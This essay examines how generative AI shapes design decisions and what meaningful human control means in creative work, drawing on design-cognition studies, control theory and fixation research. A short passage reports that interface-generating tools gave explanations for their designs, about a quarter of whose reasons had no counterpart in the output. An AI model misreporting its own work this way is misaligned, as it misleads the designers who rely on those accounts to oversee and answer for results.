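# Human control over creative decisions when generative AI shapes a design project

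## The decisions that give a design project its direction

A generative model is an AI system that produces text, images, code or other content from an instruction. Designers of products, services, interfaces, graphics, games and buildings took up these models after 2022, when the open release of the image generator Stable Diffusion set off what *When Discourse Stalls* (van der Maden, van der Burg et al., 2025) calls a boom. Designers now also use generative models to summarise background research, propose ideas, lay out apps and write their code. They are glad to hand over some of this work, but some of it involves making decisions, and a handful of decisions settle most of a design project's outcome.

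Problem framing means deciding what problem the project should solve, for whom, and what to leave out. Concept generation means coming up with design concepts, the main ideas of possible solutions before anyone has worked out the details. Concept selection means choosing which concept to develop. Value setting means deciding which human values the design should serve and which come first when they conflict.

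*Creativity in the design process* (Dorst and Cross, 2001) reports an experiment in which all four appear. Nine industrial designers, each with at least five years in practice, had two and a half hours to produce a concept for a litter disposal system in a new Dutch train, thinking aloud throughout. Some began with value setting. Before drawing a bin, they decided whose interests should have priority among the manufacturer who was the client, the railway company, the passengers and the cleaners. Others worked on the boundaries of the task. One designer noticed after twenty minutes that the brief said "litter system", took this to include getting the litter off the train, and later narrowed the task again by keeping the existing way of emptying the bins. Another thought of replacing the bins with a hole in the floor, asked about the train's toilets, and was shocked to learn that they were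 just holes in the floor. He made the toilets part of his problem and began to design a container that would suck in and compress all the litter.

His case shows how an early choice limits later ones. Once the problem included the toilets, a bin with a better lid no longer counted as a solution, however well someone drew it, so nobody had to reject it.

The choice of concept also depends on values, because any ranking of concepts implies an order of values, even if nobody has written it down. Five design teachers scored the nine concepts from 1 to 10 on several criteria. The suction container scored highest on ergonomics (8.6) and creativity, while a different design scored highest on aesthetics, business aspects and overall judgement. The concept with the highest technical score (7.2) got only 3.8 overall, the second lowest of the nine. A jury that put technical soundness first would therefore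 have picked a design that the same teachers thought poor overall.

### Why the decisions do not come in order

Studies of designers at work describe a messier process than framing the problem, generating concepts, choosing one and then drawing it. This makes it harder for a manager to hand some stages to a machine and keep the others.

The brief for the train mentioned newspapers in several scattered places. They made up 40 per cent of the bins' contents, passengers left them on the luggage racks, cleaners complained about collecting them, and the railway company was thinking about recycling. All nine designers put these scraps together into one idea: collect the newspapers separately. Dorst and Cross describe what happened next as the problem and the solution developing together, or "co-evolution". A designer explores the problem and finds a partial structure in it, here the cluster of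 facts about newspapers. That structure suggests part of a solution, a separate place for newspapers. The designer develops this part and carries it back to the problem, which now looks different: the job concerns newspapers as much as bins. The exchange continues until problem and solution fit each other. (The term has since spread, and *The Evolution of “Co-evolution” (Part I)*, a critical review, found it in use for several distinct concepts. The meaning here is the one just described.)

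The newspaper idea also served as what the design researcher Darke (1979) called a primary generator, an early idea around which a designer organises the rest. Darke had interviewed outstanding architects and found, as Cross (2001) summarises in *Design Cognition*, that they used strong guiding themes to set the boundaries of the problem and the goals of the solution. A primary generator makes an open-ended brief workable, but designers are reluctant to abandon it. Cross cites case studies in which architects went to great lengths to save an initial idea that had run into severe trouble, and studies of mechanical engineers who patched a failing proposal when they could have replaced it. This habit is distinct from design fixation, which means sticking to features of an example one has seen. It is not simply a fault, since Cross found the same tenacity among the best designers. He also warns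 that much of this research rests on very few subjects and that few people have repeated the studies. Still, if the pattern holds even roughly, whoever supplies the first workable idea strongly influences everything after it.

Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think while they work, gave the most detailed account of the process. In what he called reflection-in-action, the designer makes a move, sees the result and reframes the situation in response. *Kinds of Seeing in Designing*, by Schön and Wiggins, describes an architecture student named Petra who is designing a school. She has drawn six classroom units and judges them "too small in scale to do much with", so she regroups them into three L-shapes. She meant only to fix the scale, and the change does that, but in the new drawing she notices two effects she hadn't planned. The L-shapes put neighbouring grades side by side, which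 she had wanted for educational reasons, and they create a space that could serve as a home base for the children. From then on, she will be reluctant to make any change that would spoil the home base.

On this account, a move succeeds when the designer gets what she intended and also likes what she did not intend. Somebody has to look at the result and judge both. Petra's intention was incomplete at the start and developed as she drew. In the paper's words, "An evolving intention is one of the outputs of her designing." A brief can therefore leave out both things the client knows but forgot to mention and things nobody has decided yet, because people will only find out what they want by seeing a version of it. Asking the client more questions helps with the first kind of gap but does little for the second.

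### How a generative model fills the gaps in a brief

A human designer with a thin brief can ask questions, guess or redefine the job. A generative model can also respond with a question, but it usually returns a finished-looking result. An image of a train bin must have a colour, a size and a position in the carriage. If the instruction doesn't specify these, the model fills them in with whatever its training has made likely. The instruction "design a litter bin for a train" also frames the problem by assuming that the answer is a bin. The likely result is a picture of a bin that doesn't address the toilets or the newspapers.

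Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often this gap-filling gives people what they would have asked for. They call a prompt underspecified when it omits essential requirements, leaving several valid but inconsistent results possible. For three text tasks (explaining code, advising travellers and describing products), they drew up 60 plausible requirements, wrote prompts that each stated half of a task's requirements, and checked the outputs against all of them. In 41.1 per cent of cases, the outputs met an omitted requirement almost every time. The rate was 70.7 per cent for format requirements and 22.9 per cent for conditional requirements, which apply only in certain circumstances, such as a requirement to warn about the weather at the destination.

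The defaults also changed between model versions. From one 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to the next, outputs became 48 per cent less likely to be easy to skim when the prompt did not ask for this. Stating every requirement in the prompt did not solve the problem, because the models' accuracy on stated requirements fell by as much as 19 per cent as the list grew.

These were text tasks, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. The stronger models in the test did better, so today's models would probably fill more gaps correctly. But the researchers deliberately collected requirements that many people were likely to share. Requirements specific to one project, the kind that make a design fit its place and users, are much harder to infer from what is common. If models get better at guessing common needs, the requirements they still miss could even become harder to notice, because everything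 around them would look right.

The output also doesn't reliably show where the instructions had gaps. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which language models showed little uncertainty when they interpreted vague sentences. It also cites a test in which software agents were given incomplete instructions. Follow-up exchanges improved the results, but the agents had trouble detecting that the instructions were ambiguous.

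When people generate a user interface from a prompt, they often do not know what to specify and lack the vocabulary for it, and the tool makes "countless design decisions" without explaining them, according to *Bridging Gulfs in UI Generation through Semantic Guidance* (2026). *LEGOUI* (2026) points out that when the result looks wrong, a beginner may not be able to tell whether the fault lies in the prompt, in how the model interpreted it or in an assumption added during generation. Asking again often makes the tool regenerate the whole interface and reinterpret the earlier instructions, so decisions the user was happy with can disappear.

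A written explanation alongside the design may not solve this, because the reasons it gives may not match the design. *Design Theater* (2026) tested the explanations that five interface-generating tools gave for their own designs, and roughly one stated reason in four had no counterpart in the interface. The tools' designs were also similar in visual appearance and layout, though colour varied more. This could be because each tool fills gaps with likely content, but similar training data or shared components could produce the same pattern. People converge too. Nine experienced designers all had the newspaper idea and all thought it original, but they built it into quite different designs, from a rack on the side of a bin to one at the end of each passenger compartment.

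Gap-filling also changes the loop of moving and seeing. Peng, Mackay and Koch (2026), in *Design Generative AI for Practitioners*, note that a designer's "variation" is a deliberate change made to explore a possibility, while an image generator's is often the result of different random noise. Petra could learn from her L-shapes because she knew what she had changed and why. A designer looking at four variations that differ by chance can still react to them and find something good, but she has made no move whose success or failure could teach her anything. Peng and colleagues warn that over repeated rounds the results frequently drift away from what the designer set out to do.

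### How designers use the tools now

How much of this matters in a project depends on the job the designer gives the model. In the simplest use, the designer prompts the model for an image, a screen or a piece of text and decides what to do with the result. The designer has already framed the problem, at least in outline, and the model fills in what the prompt left open.

A model can also propose several options and rank them, which involves it in concept selection and, because every ranking needs criteria, in value setting. *Brief2Design* (2026) presents a tool for graphic designers that does the first of these, proposing options. The tool extracts the requirements from a client's brief and points out what seems to be missing, then shows alternatives for wording, imagery and style, which the designer recombines. Pointing out the gaps is better than filling them silently, but a model still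 produces the list of what is missing, so the tool also helps frame the problem.

In the third use, the model works as an agent, which carries out a task in many steps and chooses the intermediate steps itself. An agent that receives a brief and returns a working prototype may have made all four decisions, and the person who commissioned the work may see only the prototype.

The best series of adoption figures comes from surveys of architecture practices by the Royal Institute of British Architects (RIBA). The lawyers Croft and Benz (2026) report in *RIBA AI Report 2026 charts the growing role of artificial intelligence* that the share of practices using AI at least occasionally rose from 41 per cent in 2024 to 59 per cent in 2025 and 74 per cent in 2026. *AI adoption reaches tipping point across UK architecture* (Construction Industry Council, 2026) applies the last two figures to use "for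 most projects", which would be a much stronger claim. "At least occasionally" fits better with RIBA's previous report (2025), which referred only to practices that "used AI".

Early-stage visualisation was the most common purpose for AI in 2026, reported by 56 per cent of users, while 40 per cent used it to check designs against standards and regulations and 24 per cent used it for specifications or technical design. Croft and Benz also report that 73 per cent of users said their productivity was higher, but only 17 per cent agreed that their designs were better. Only 19 per cent of practices had a written AI policy.

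Reported AI use is higher among designers of digital products, but the figures are less reliable. In a 2026 survey by the design school Designlab, nearly 60 per cent of designers said AI was moderately or extensively part of their work, up from 44.3 per cent a year earlier, and 6 per cent did not use it at all. UX Tools' *State of Prototyping* (2026), a survey of 1,478 designers and builders, found that the most-used design tool after Figma, the standard program for drawing interfaces, is now an AI tool. The investment firm Designer Fund (2026) found that designers regularly use an average of seven ready-made AI tools. It also described designers who set up agents so that colleagues without design training can produce work in the company's style. None of these three organisations is a professional body, and the people who answer such surveys may well be keener on AI than the rest of the profession,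 but AI use is changing in the same direction in architecture.

Designers use generative AI most visibly in concept generation, which includes early-stage visualisation. *Creative Expertise and Generative AI in Visual Design Practice* (Matthews, Nairn and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which experts used generative models heavily for first ideas and prototypes but kept critical decisions for discussion among people. This suggests that concept selection remains largely human, though people may be choosing from a list that a model wrote. Framing is harder to observe, but architects expect it to change. In 2025 RIBA reported that only 10 per cent of them thought briefing, concept design and spatial coordination would be unaffected by AI, digitalisation and automation. Value setting hardly appears as a use of AI in any of these figures. Few designers would say they ask a model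 whose interests come first, but when a model fills in a missing priority, its output still contains an answer to that question.

So when the model proposes and a person decides, as is usual, the person may have less control than it seems. Imagine a design manager who types a sentence about litter on trains, receives five polished concepts for a bin, and approves the third after careful thought. Her approval is real, and she could have refused. But she never considered the cleaners or the newspapers, and did not know there was anything to consider. Her approval alone does not establish that she has what philosophers and lawyers call meaningful human control. That depends on when a person who approves a result is still directing it.

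## What makes human control over creative work meaningful

Campaigners against autonomous weapons were the first to demand "meaningful human control", and their problem was much like the design manager's. An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without further human intervention. A soldier who only presses a button when a light comes on adds little control, because he has neither the information nor the options to decide anything. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by Article 36, a UK non-governmental organisation. By 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

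The phrase "meaningful human control" spread faster than agreement on what it means. Roff and Moyes (2021), writing for Article 36, treat the word "meaningful" mainly as a sign that the concept still needs a collective definition. States at the UN talks have endorsed the principle that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use lethal force, but Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, point out that the consensus goes no further. Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* lists some factors that Roff and Moyes put forward, including predictable technology, accurate information for users, the chance to intervene in time and mechanisms for accountability. Most of these would also suit a design studio, except for predictability, because a designer may use an image generator precisely for the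 kind of surprise that a commander does not want from a weapon.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), is the most influential attempt to define meaningful human control. They started from "guidance control", a concept that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed to explain when people are morally responsible for their actions. On this theory, a person is responsible only if the process that leads her to act responds to reasons, meaning that if there were a strong reason to act differently, she would recognise it and act on it in a wide enough range of circumstances. Someone with agoraphobia may see a stranger in trouble in the street and know that she ought to go out and help, but be unable to. She is excused because the process that leads her to act does not respond to that reason.

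The process must also be the person's own. She has to see that her choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame her for them. Someone who knowingly settles an important question by tossing a coin meets this condition and cannot blame the coin for the result. A designer who knowingly accepts whatever image a model next generates from random noise is in much the same position.

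Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the process beyond the person's mind to include the machines she acts through. They turned responsiveness to reasons into a condition called tracking, which requires the whole system, people and machines together, to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts. They took the term from Robert Nozick, who held that a true belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not have held it had it been false. Similarly, a system that tracks a reason would act on it if it were present and do something else if it were absent. In one of their examples, an image classifier told wolves from huskies without error, but it was detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. It would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

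A generated design can give the right result for the wrong reason in the same way. Suppose a designer wants a train bin that a short cleaner can empty, and the model returns a low one. If it would have returned a low bin anyway, because most pictures of bins show low ones, the design meets her need, but her reason had no effect on it. Likewise, language models often met unstated requirements in the experiment on underspecified prompts. Their outputs were what people were likely to want, but someone who wanted the opposite and gave the same prompt would have received the same outputs.

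Ownership became the tracing condition, which requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to see that others may hold her to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but consider its use the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility for its use but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then meets the condition, which leaves a responsibility gap, a harm for which no one can properly answer. The design manager could easily end up in the same situation. The engineers behind her image generator know that it fills in missing details with likely content, but they don't feel responsible for a bin on a train. She does feel responsible, but she may assume that five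 polished concepts reflect some thought about the cleaners.

Tracing can also lead to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to respond to anything at the moment of the crash, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. Similarly, a manager who agrees to a schedule that leaves no time to examine the results cannot later use that as an excuse.

Neither condition requires anyone to be directly involved in the action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that highly autonomous machines can remain under human control, provided that they respond to the right reasons and somebody understands the machines. The right reasons depend partly on how far back from the action one looks. Veluwenkamp (2022) describes a "proximity scale" that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed in work on self-driving cars. A driver may want the car to steer right to leave the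 motorway, get home, go to bed early and, further off, do well at work. The reasons nearest to the action are usually simpler and closer to it in time.

Design instructions also have near and more distant reasons behind them. A designer may ask for a narrower slot in the lid of a bin to keep newspapers out, so that the railway company can recycle them. A model that narrows the slot has responded to the near reason. If it then adds a wide flap at the side, it has obeyed her only instruction but defeated its purpose. A tool that does exactly what people tell it may therefore still track their aims poorly.

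Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turned the two conditions into four properties that developers can work towards, using automated cars and AI-based hiring as examples. First, the system should have an explicit boundary that covers what it ought to do as well as what it can do. A hammer can injure someone, but its proper use is on nails. Second, people and machines should have compatible representations of the task. In hiring, applicants and employers need to mean the same thing by "teamwork" or "creativity", and the software needs to apply that meaning. A similar difficulty arises when someone asks an image generator for something "friendly". Third, a person's responsibility should match what they are able and entitled to do. Fourth, human decisions and the system's actions should be linked in both directions, so that a person who makes a morally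 significant decision knows at the time that they are responsible for it, and anyone who examines the outcome later can find the decisions behind it.

The property about responsibility amounts to an ordering:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

A person should be held responsible only for what she has the authority to control, and given authority only over what she is able to control. Final approval gives her authority without making her more able to control the work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention a manager who has the final say on hiring but merely signs off the software's recommendations. The manager with the train bins did better, but careful thought about five bins could not have told her about the newspapers.

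### When the work produces the reasons

In the cases behind this theory, most of the relevant reasons exist before the machine acts, such as soldiers' duty not to kill civilians and passengers' wish to arrive alive. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare tracking to the mercury in a thermometer, which rises and falls with a room temperature that exists whether or not the thermometer is there.

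Creative work often lacks this independence. Petra, the architecture student, did not want a home base for the children until she saw room for one in her drawing. A machine that perfectly tracked her initial intentions could not have aimed for one.

The older theory allows reasons to change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the system to accommodate an agent's new reasons, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want people and machines to update their representations as reasons shift. A system that helps produce the reasons it then responds to is a harder case, because agreement between its output and a person's reasons no longer shows which is following the other.

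Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, describes a user who asks a generative model for a cat in boots and gets one. The user can keep adjusting the prompt and choosing among candidates, but the model's default style and the interface design determine which directions are easy to express, and the user's taste may gradually narrow to fit them. Personalisation can make this worse through what Cao calls a "preference-locking loop". The system predicts what a user will like from what she liked before and offers more of it, and her acceptance becomes data for the next prediction. Predicting that she will like blue because she used to is different from responding to her reason for using blue in this particular work.

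Cao's remedy is dynamic-reflexive tracking, which has four conditions. The creator's reasons may form and change during the work, but they must still guide it.

Cao calls the first condition diachronic (over time) reason formation. The process must let the creator form new reasons from new material, surprises and her own evaluations. A tool fails this condition if it holds her to her first prompt or her past preferences. An agent that turns a brief into a finished product would also seem to fail, however faithful it is, if it shows her nothing while she can still change her mind.

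Reflective uptake means the creator evaluates the new reasons and accepts, rejects or reinterprets them. Without this, her preferences may come to match the outputs. Cao does not require creators to explain every choice, since much artistic judgement is tacit. A designer may be able to say only that something is wrong with a layout. Her judgement still counts if it is consistent in what she distinguishes, rejects and revises, and if it remains open to later reflection.

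A creator can also sincerely hold a reason that has no effect on the work. Trajectory efficacy therefore requires that changes in the creator's reasons alter her later choices and the direction of the work. This requirement guards against explanations given afterwards, since anyone can look at a successful image and claim that it was exactly what she intended. Cao applies Nozick's kind of question to the whole course of a project, asking whether the work would have developed differently if the creator's reasons had been different.

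The last condition is contestability and redirection. A creator's rejection of an output must affect what comes next, and the creator must be able to start in a direction that the system has not offered. According to Cao, current tools make this difficult because users can often correct them only by typing more natural language, the tools respond inconsistently to corrections, and their outputs tend to return to the same default styles.

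Cao adds to these a minimal form of tracing, which requires an identifiable person who understands what the AI did in this task, what it can do and what its limits are, and who can answer for the key choices. The system does not need to understand anyone's reasons, as long as its later outputs change in a reasonably stable and useful way when the creator revises a judgement or objects to something.

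The proposal has not been tested. It appeared as a preprint in September 2026, and Cao describes it as an account of which kinds of control should count, without a validated way to measure them. Cao doesn't specify how strongly creators' reasons must steer the work for their control to count, and the accompanying questions for creators are an aid to reflection, not a test of authorship. But the account can already sort cases that simpler measures get wrong.

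### Forty images and three instructions

Imagine that the railway company wants a poster about newspapers on trains, and that it asks two designers for one.

Lotte types "a friendly poster asking passengers to recycle their newspapers" into an image generator. She doesn't like the result, so she regenerates until she has forty images. She looks through them all and submits the thirty-first, which she thinks looks best.

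Bram spends a morning on the train and notices that passengers pick up newspapers others have left behind. He chooses the second reader of a newspaper as the theme for a poster and writes down his criteria: a passenger must understand it from her seat within three seconds, it must work without words, and its tone must not be scolding. He gives all of this to an AI agent, which generates images, discards most of them, lays out the rest and prepares the files for printing. The first batch shows a newspaper on an empty seat. Bram sees that the newspaper looks forgotten, and realises that he is interested in one person doing another a small favour. He tells the agent to drop the empty seat and show the newspaper passing between two people. After the next batch, he approves a poster without having drawn or edited anything himself.

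Lotte intervened about forty times, while Bram gave his original instructions, one change of direction and an approval. On Cao's account, Bram still has the better claim to have directed the work.

The difference lies in what each intervention did. Every time Lotte pressed the button, the generator made a fresh attempt from the same prompt. Her rejection of the twelfth image had no influence on the thirteenth. If she had disliked the twelfth for some other reason, or had liked it and pressed the button by accident, the chances for the thirteenth would have been exactly the same. So there was no trajectory for her reasons to alter. Her choice at the end did have an effect, and a designer with a different eye would have picked a different image. But choosing one option out of forty conveys at most log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits of information, which is less than the answers to six yes-or-no questions.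 One sentence, the model and chance settled everything else. (Bits measure how much a choice narrows the possibilities and say nothing about its importance, so the figure does not make her choice worthless.)

Bram's second thought, by contrast, changed everything that followed it. He was responding to something the agent had produced, he could say what was wrong with the empty seat, and he asked for a picture the agent had not proposed. The agent had also discarded most of the images based on its own reading of "must not scold", which the story has not mentioned. Whether Bram meets the tracing condition depends on what he knows about this. If he knows that it happened and has checked how the agent applied the phrase, he can answer for the result. If he doesn't know that the discarded images existed, he is less able to answer for it than he seems.

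Giving the credit to whoever intervenes less would be just as wrong. Suppose Lotte notices around the tenth image that the smiling faces bother her, works out that they make the poster look like an advertisement for a bank, and asks for hands instead. If she continues like that, her forty rounds become a real exploration, and she may have as good a claim to the credit as Bram. Or suppose Bram had asked a model for a theme and a list of criteria and passed both to the agent unchanged. Hardly any of the judgement would be his, even though he would still have "set the theme and criteria".

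Other people may disagree. Cao cites experiments by Formosa and colleagues (2025) in which people gave a human writer less credit for authorship, and less responsibility, as outside help increased. It did not matter much whether the help came from a person or from AI. Judges who reason like that could well rank Bram below Lotte, since he had far more help.

Cao distinguishes outsourcing technical execution, which may even increase a person's creative agency, from outsourcing creative judgement, which threatens it. This matters to people who have something to express and never learned to draw. The line is, however, harder to find in design than Cao suggests. Regrouping the classrooms was execution, but it was also how Petra came to see the home base. A designer who delegates all the drawing misses the small discoveries that come with it, without knowing what they were. Bram avoided only part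 of this loss. He learned from the first batch, but he saw only finished versions of what the agent had kept. The safest reading of Cao's distinction is that a designer can delegate execution and keep control as long as she still sees enough of the intermediate results to have second thoughts.

### Telling a change of mind from drift

The account depends most on reflective uptake, which is also the hardest condition to check. Cao accepts that nobody's reasons are wholly her own, since teachers, colleagues, markets and traditions shape every designer. A model may also change a designer's mind without reducing her agency, as long as she can absorb, question, revise or reject its influence. Problems start when that influence becomes difficult to identify, contest or redirect.

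A designer who has used the same image generator every day for six months may come to prefer the soft light and rounded shapes it tends to produce. Work without them now looks unfinished to her. Her taste formed over time, so she meets the condition about reason formation. Her taste also guides her prompts and selections, and the generator produces what she asks for, so she meets the condition of trajectory efficacy too. She endorses her taste and can defend it well. She could ask for something harsher, but she no longer wants to. To others, and probably to herself, she seems to have found her style.

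Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare a system without tracing to a manipulated or indoctrinated person, whose behaviour responds to someone else's reasons rather than her own. The comparison only partly fits a generator. Its defaults may reflect a decision by the company that made it, but they may also reflect only what was common in the training data. In that case, the designer has drifted towards a taste that nobody chose. This is hard to call manipulation, but the designer is not exercising much control either.

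Some evidence can distinguish the two, though none of it is conclusive. A reason the designer has adopted should connect with reasons she has apart from the image. Petra valued the L-shapes partly for educational reasons she held before she drew them. Bram's objection to the empty seat came from what he had seen on the train. A preference that connects with nothing outside the generator's pictures is more suspect, although an articulate designer can always invent a connection.

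Her behaviour with other tools and the images she has rejected are also evidence. If her taste moves to harsh contrast within weeks of switching to a generator that favours it, the tool was probably shaping her choices. If she never rejects an attractive image as unsuitable for the job, there is little sign that anything other than attractiveness guides her. Cao proposes similar research, comparing what creators say about their work with their revision histories, rejections and changes of direction.

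A revision history cannot settle whether a designer's decisions meet Fischer and Ravizza's test, which concerns how her decision process would respond to a strong contrary reason. A designer who has accepted every proposal may have lost the ability to object, or may have had no reason to. To find out, someone would have to give her a reason, for instance by including a good-looking proposal that violates the brief among the others and seeing whether she notices. Without such a check, a series of decisions can only make reflective uptake more or less plausible, and a single approval shows very little, even with a well-written justification.

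### Whose reasons count

The poster has another problem that none of Cao's conditions would reveal. It encourages passengers to leave their newspapers for the next reader, and most will leave them on the luggage racks, which the cleaners were already complaining about. Bram's reasons shaped the poster from beginning to end, without any influence from the cleaners' reasons.

Cao's account gives no grounds for objecting to this, because it says the purpose of control in creative work is to sustain the creator's agency and her claim to authorship, which the paper distinguishes from safety and accountability. The account also allows for shared authorship. When several people take part, it should be possible to explain how each person's judgements shaped the part they take credit for. But cleaners want a poster that doesn't make their work harder, rather than credit for it.

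Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave open which people and which reasons a system should respond to. Their definition of tracking requires only that the reasons be human, and they treat the rest as a moral question to settle for each kind of system. A system can therefore be under meaningful human control while it serves bad ends. For an automated car, they count traffic rules as well as the driver's wishes. A train carriage seems to call for a similar list, which would include the reasons of the client, the passengers, the cleaners and the designer.

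Veluwenkamp finds a further ambiguity in the word "reasons". A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, which on a standard view is a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes that it will rain and does not want to get wet. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. People can be wrong about the facts, as Alida is in that case, or about what the facts count in favour of. Veluwenkamp argues that meaningful human control must concern normative reasons. Someone with an irresistible addiction acts effectively on her desires, but she lacks control because she cannot respond to her good reasons for stopping.

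The distinction helps explain what is odd about the poster. Bram believed that passengers like to pick up a second-hand newspaper. If they do in the morning but nobody wants one by the afternoon, the facts did not support his motivating reason for half the day. The poster is still his, because being mistaken does not stop him from being its author. But a system that faithfully carries out a mistaken belief is not good enough for the people who have to live with the design.

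Cao's account is mostly about motivating reasons, though Cao does not use the term. That focus may well be right for authorship, because credit goes to particular people and motivating reasons, as states of mind, also belong to particular people. Veluwenkamp considered a version of meaningful human control that tracks motivating reasons and warned that theories of moral responsibility could no longer justify it. It would need another justification, which authorship might provide.

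Normative reasons often do not belong to anyone in particular. If a design makes cleaners stretch to reach the luggage racks, that counts against it for the designer, the client and the company that runs the agent alike. Many moral theories hold that all reasons are like this. If so, Veluwenkamp points out, asking whose reasons the system tracked cannot show who is responsible for a result, because the reasons were everybody's. He prefers to separate the two conditions, so that tracking would establish whether the system responds to the reasons and facts that matter, and tracing alone would establish who is responsible. A design project can adopt this approach without settling the philosophical dispute. It would ask whether the design responds to the needs of the people it affects, and separately which person understood enough, and had enough authority, to answer for it.

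"Meaningful human control" can refer to quite different things, even within one project. Liu and Xu report that Robbins (2024) examined the phrase word by word to show how many meanings it has. In a design project, the human might be the designer, the client or the passenger, and the control might cover the brief, the prompt or only the final choice. Cao cites Davidovic (2023) as arguing that what control requires depends on its purpose. To prevent mistakes, a person should be placed where she will catch the most of them, which may be far from the final decision. But if the purpose is to let people consent to what affects them, those people need a say, however skilled the designer is.

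In design, the two purposes of control that people most easily confuse are authorship and responsibility. Control for authorship means that a creator's own judgements steered the work, so she deserves the credit. Control for responsibility means that the design responds to the reasons of the people it affects, and that someone understands the system and her own role well enough to answer for the result. Bram has control for authorship but, as far as the cleaners are concerned, lacks control for responsibility. The reverse can also happen, as when an engineer has a model lay out emergency exit signs to a published standard. If she knows where the model tends to go wrong and checks every sign before signing them off, she can answer for them completely, though hardly anyone would call her their author. Copyright law has its own tests of authorship, which Cao does not claim to settle.

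A studio that wants both kinds of control has to arrange for each separately, because giving designers more freedom to redirect the model will not bring the cleaners into the project, and a thorough review for safety and accessibility will not make the idea anyone's own. Both kinds require a designer to be able to think of something the model has not proposed, whether she wants to follow her own idea or take account of a person the model left out.

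## How the first AI proposals narrow the range of concepts

Two separate effects make it harder for a designer to think of something other than what the model has proposed. The first is design fixation, which affects an individual designer. If she asks a model for a train litter bin and the first image shows a steel box under the window, she may sketch steel boxes all morning, changing only the lid and the colour. The second is convergence, which affects designers as a group. Suppose designers at twenty railway companies ask the same model for a bin, and it gives most of them a steel box. Each might reject the box and consider five other ideas with an open mind, but if the model gives everyone the same five, the companies will still end up with similar bins. Nobody can detect convergence by watching one designer work.

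Researchers use different names for the two effects. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, describe fixation as a trap in which one user holds on to the first plausible output, and homogenisation as the drift of many designs towards one dominant look. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, call the individual effect "cognitive fixation" and use "design fixation" when creators converge on the surface features of the same examples.

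Two effects can combine to narrow the range of concepts. A model tends to give typical ideas, and once a person has read them, they come to mind more readily than the ideas she could have had on her own. Similarly, people who see part of a list have more trouble recalling the rest.

### One designer and the first example

Research on fixation is much older than generative AI. Jansson and Smith (1991) gave two groups the same design problem and showed one group an example solution. Both groups produced a similar number of designs, but the group that saw the example made designs that resembled it more.

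Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, adapted this method to image generators. In 2023, they gave 60 participants 20 minutes to sketch as many avatars as they could for a kind and caring chatbot. The brief included a picture of an avatar, "for reference only", which the researchers had drawn with 14 distinctive features. One group had no further help, another could search Google Images, and the third could use the image generator Midjourney, which returned four images for each prompt. Two raters who did not know the aim of the experiment looked for the 14 features in every sketch:

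fixation score = features repeated from the example ÷ 14

A sketch with seven of the features would score 0.5. The researchers also counted each person's sketches and the different types among them, and measured how rarely other participants had drawn the same types.

The Midjourney group copied the most features from the example avatar. Its sketches were also fewer, less varied and less original than those of the group without help. The example did not appear in Midjourney, so the copied features must have come from the participants. The researchers suggest that fixation arose both when people wrote their prompts and when they sketched in response to the images. Someone with the example in mind describes something like it, and the generator returns four polished versions. The researchers also observed "fixation displacement", in which people stopped fixating on the example and fixated on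 the AI's images instead. The fixation score would not capture this, since it counts only features of the example.

Some of the loss may occur because writing prompts and waiting for images take up part of the 20 minutes, leaving less time for sketching. This could explain the smaller number of sketches, and perhaps the lower variety, but not the copying. The experiment used a version of Midjourney that is long out of date, and a short exercise on paper differs from a project that lasts months, so the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to current practice.

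Later work gives a more mixed picture. In *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces*, Bhat, Shah and colleagues (2026) asked 14 people to redesign the Google or Apple health app with Figma Make, which turns prompts into working interfaces. The participants already used such apps and knew what they wanted to change. Their data visualisations varied a great deal, but their conversational assistants converged on the familiar chat window. They often kept or adapted features that the model had added without being asked, and the wait for each new version affected how freely they revised. These results fit the idea that people resist a model's first proposal better when they start with a specific complaint, but the study had no comparison group and didn't measure fixation.

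Telling people to be more original may not help much. De Freitas and colleagues cite experiments by Deng and others (2026) that tested an instruction to draft short ideas first and then make them bolder and more distinct. The instruction substantially increased the variety of a language model's ideas but had practically no effect on the variety of people's ideas. A project leader who notices that a designer is fixated will probably have to change what the designer looks at, because asking her to think more broadly is unlikely to be enough.

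### Many designers and the same model

The most detailed evidence on convergence concerns product ideas. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, compared 200 ideas from OpenAI's GPT-4 with 200 that business students had come up with in 2021, before chatbots were common. The task was to think of a physical product for college students that could sell for 50 dollars or less. For half of the AI ideas, the prompt included six ideas that had scored well in earlier courses. About twenty people of college age then rated each idea by how likely they were to buy the product.

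GPT-4's ideas were rated clearly higher in quality than the students'. The average purchase probability was 40.4 per cent for the students' ideas, 46.4 per cent for GPT-4's ideas when it was given no examples, and 49.3 per cent when it was given examples. Of the 40 best ideas, 35 came from GPT-4. Better wording does not explain the difference, because the students' ideas scored about the same after a model had rewritten them in GPT-4's style.

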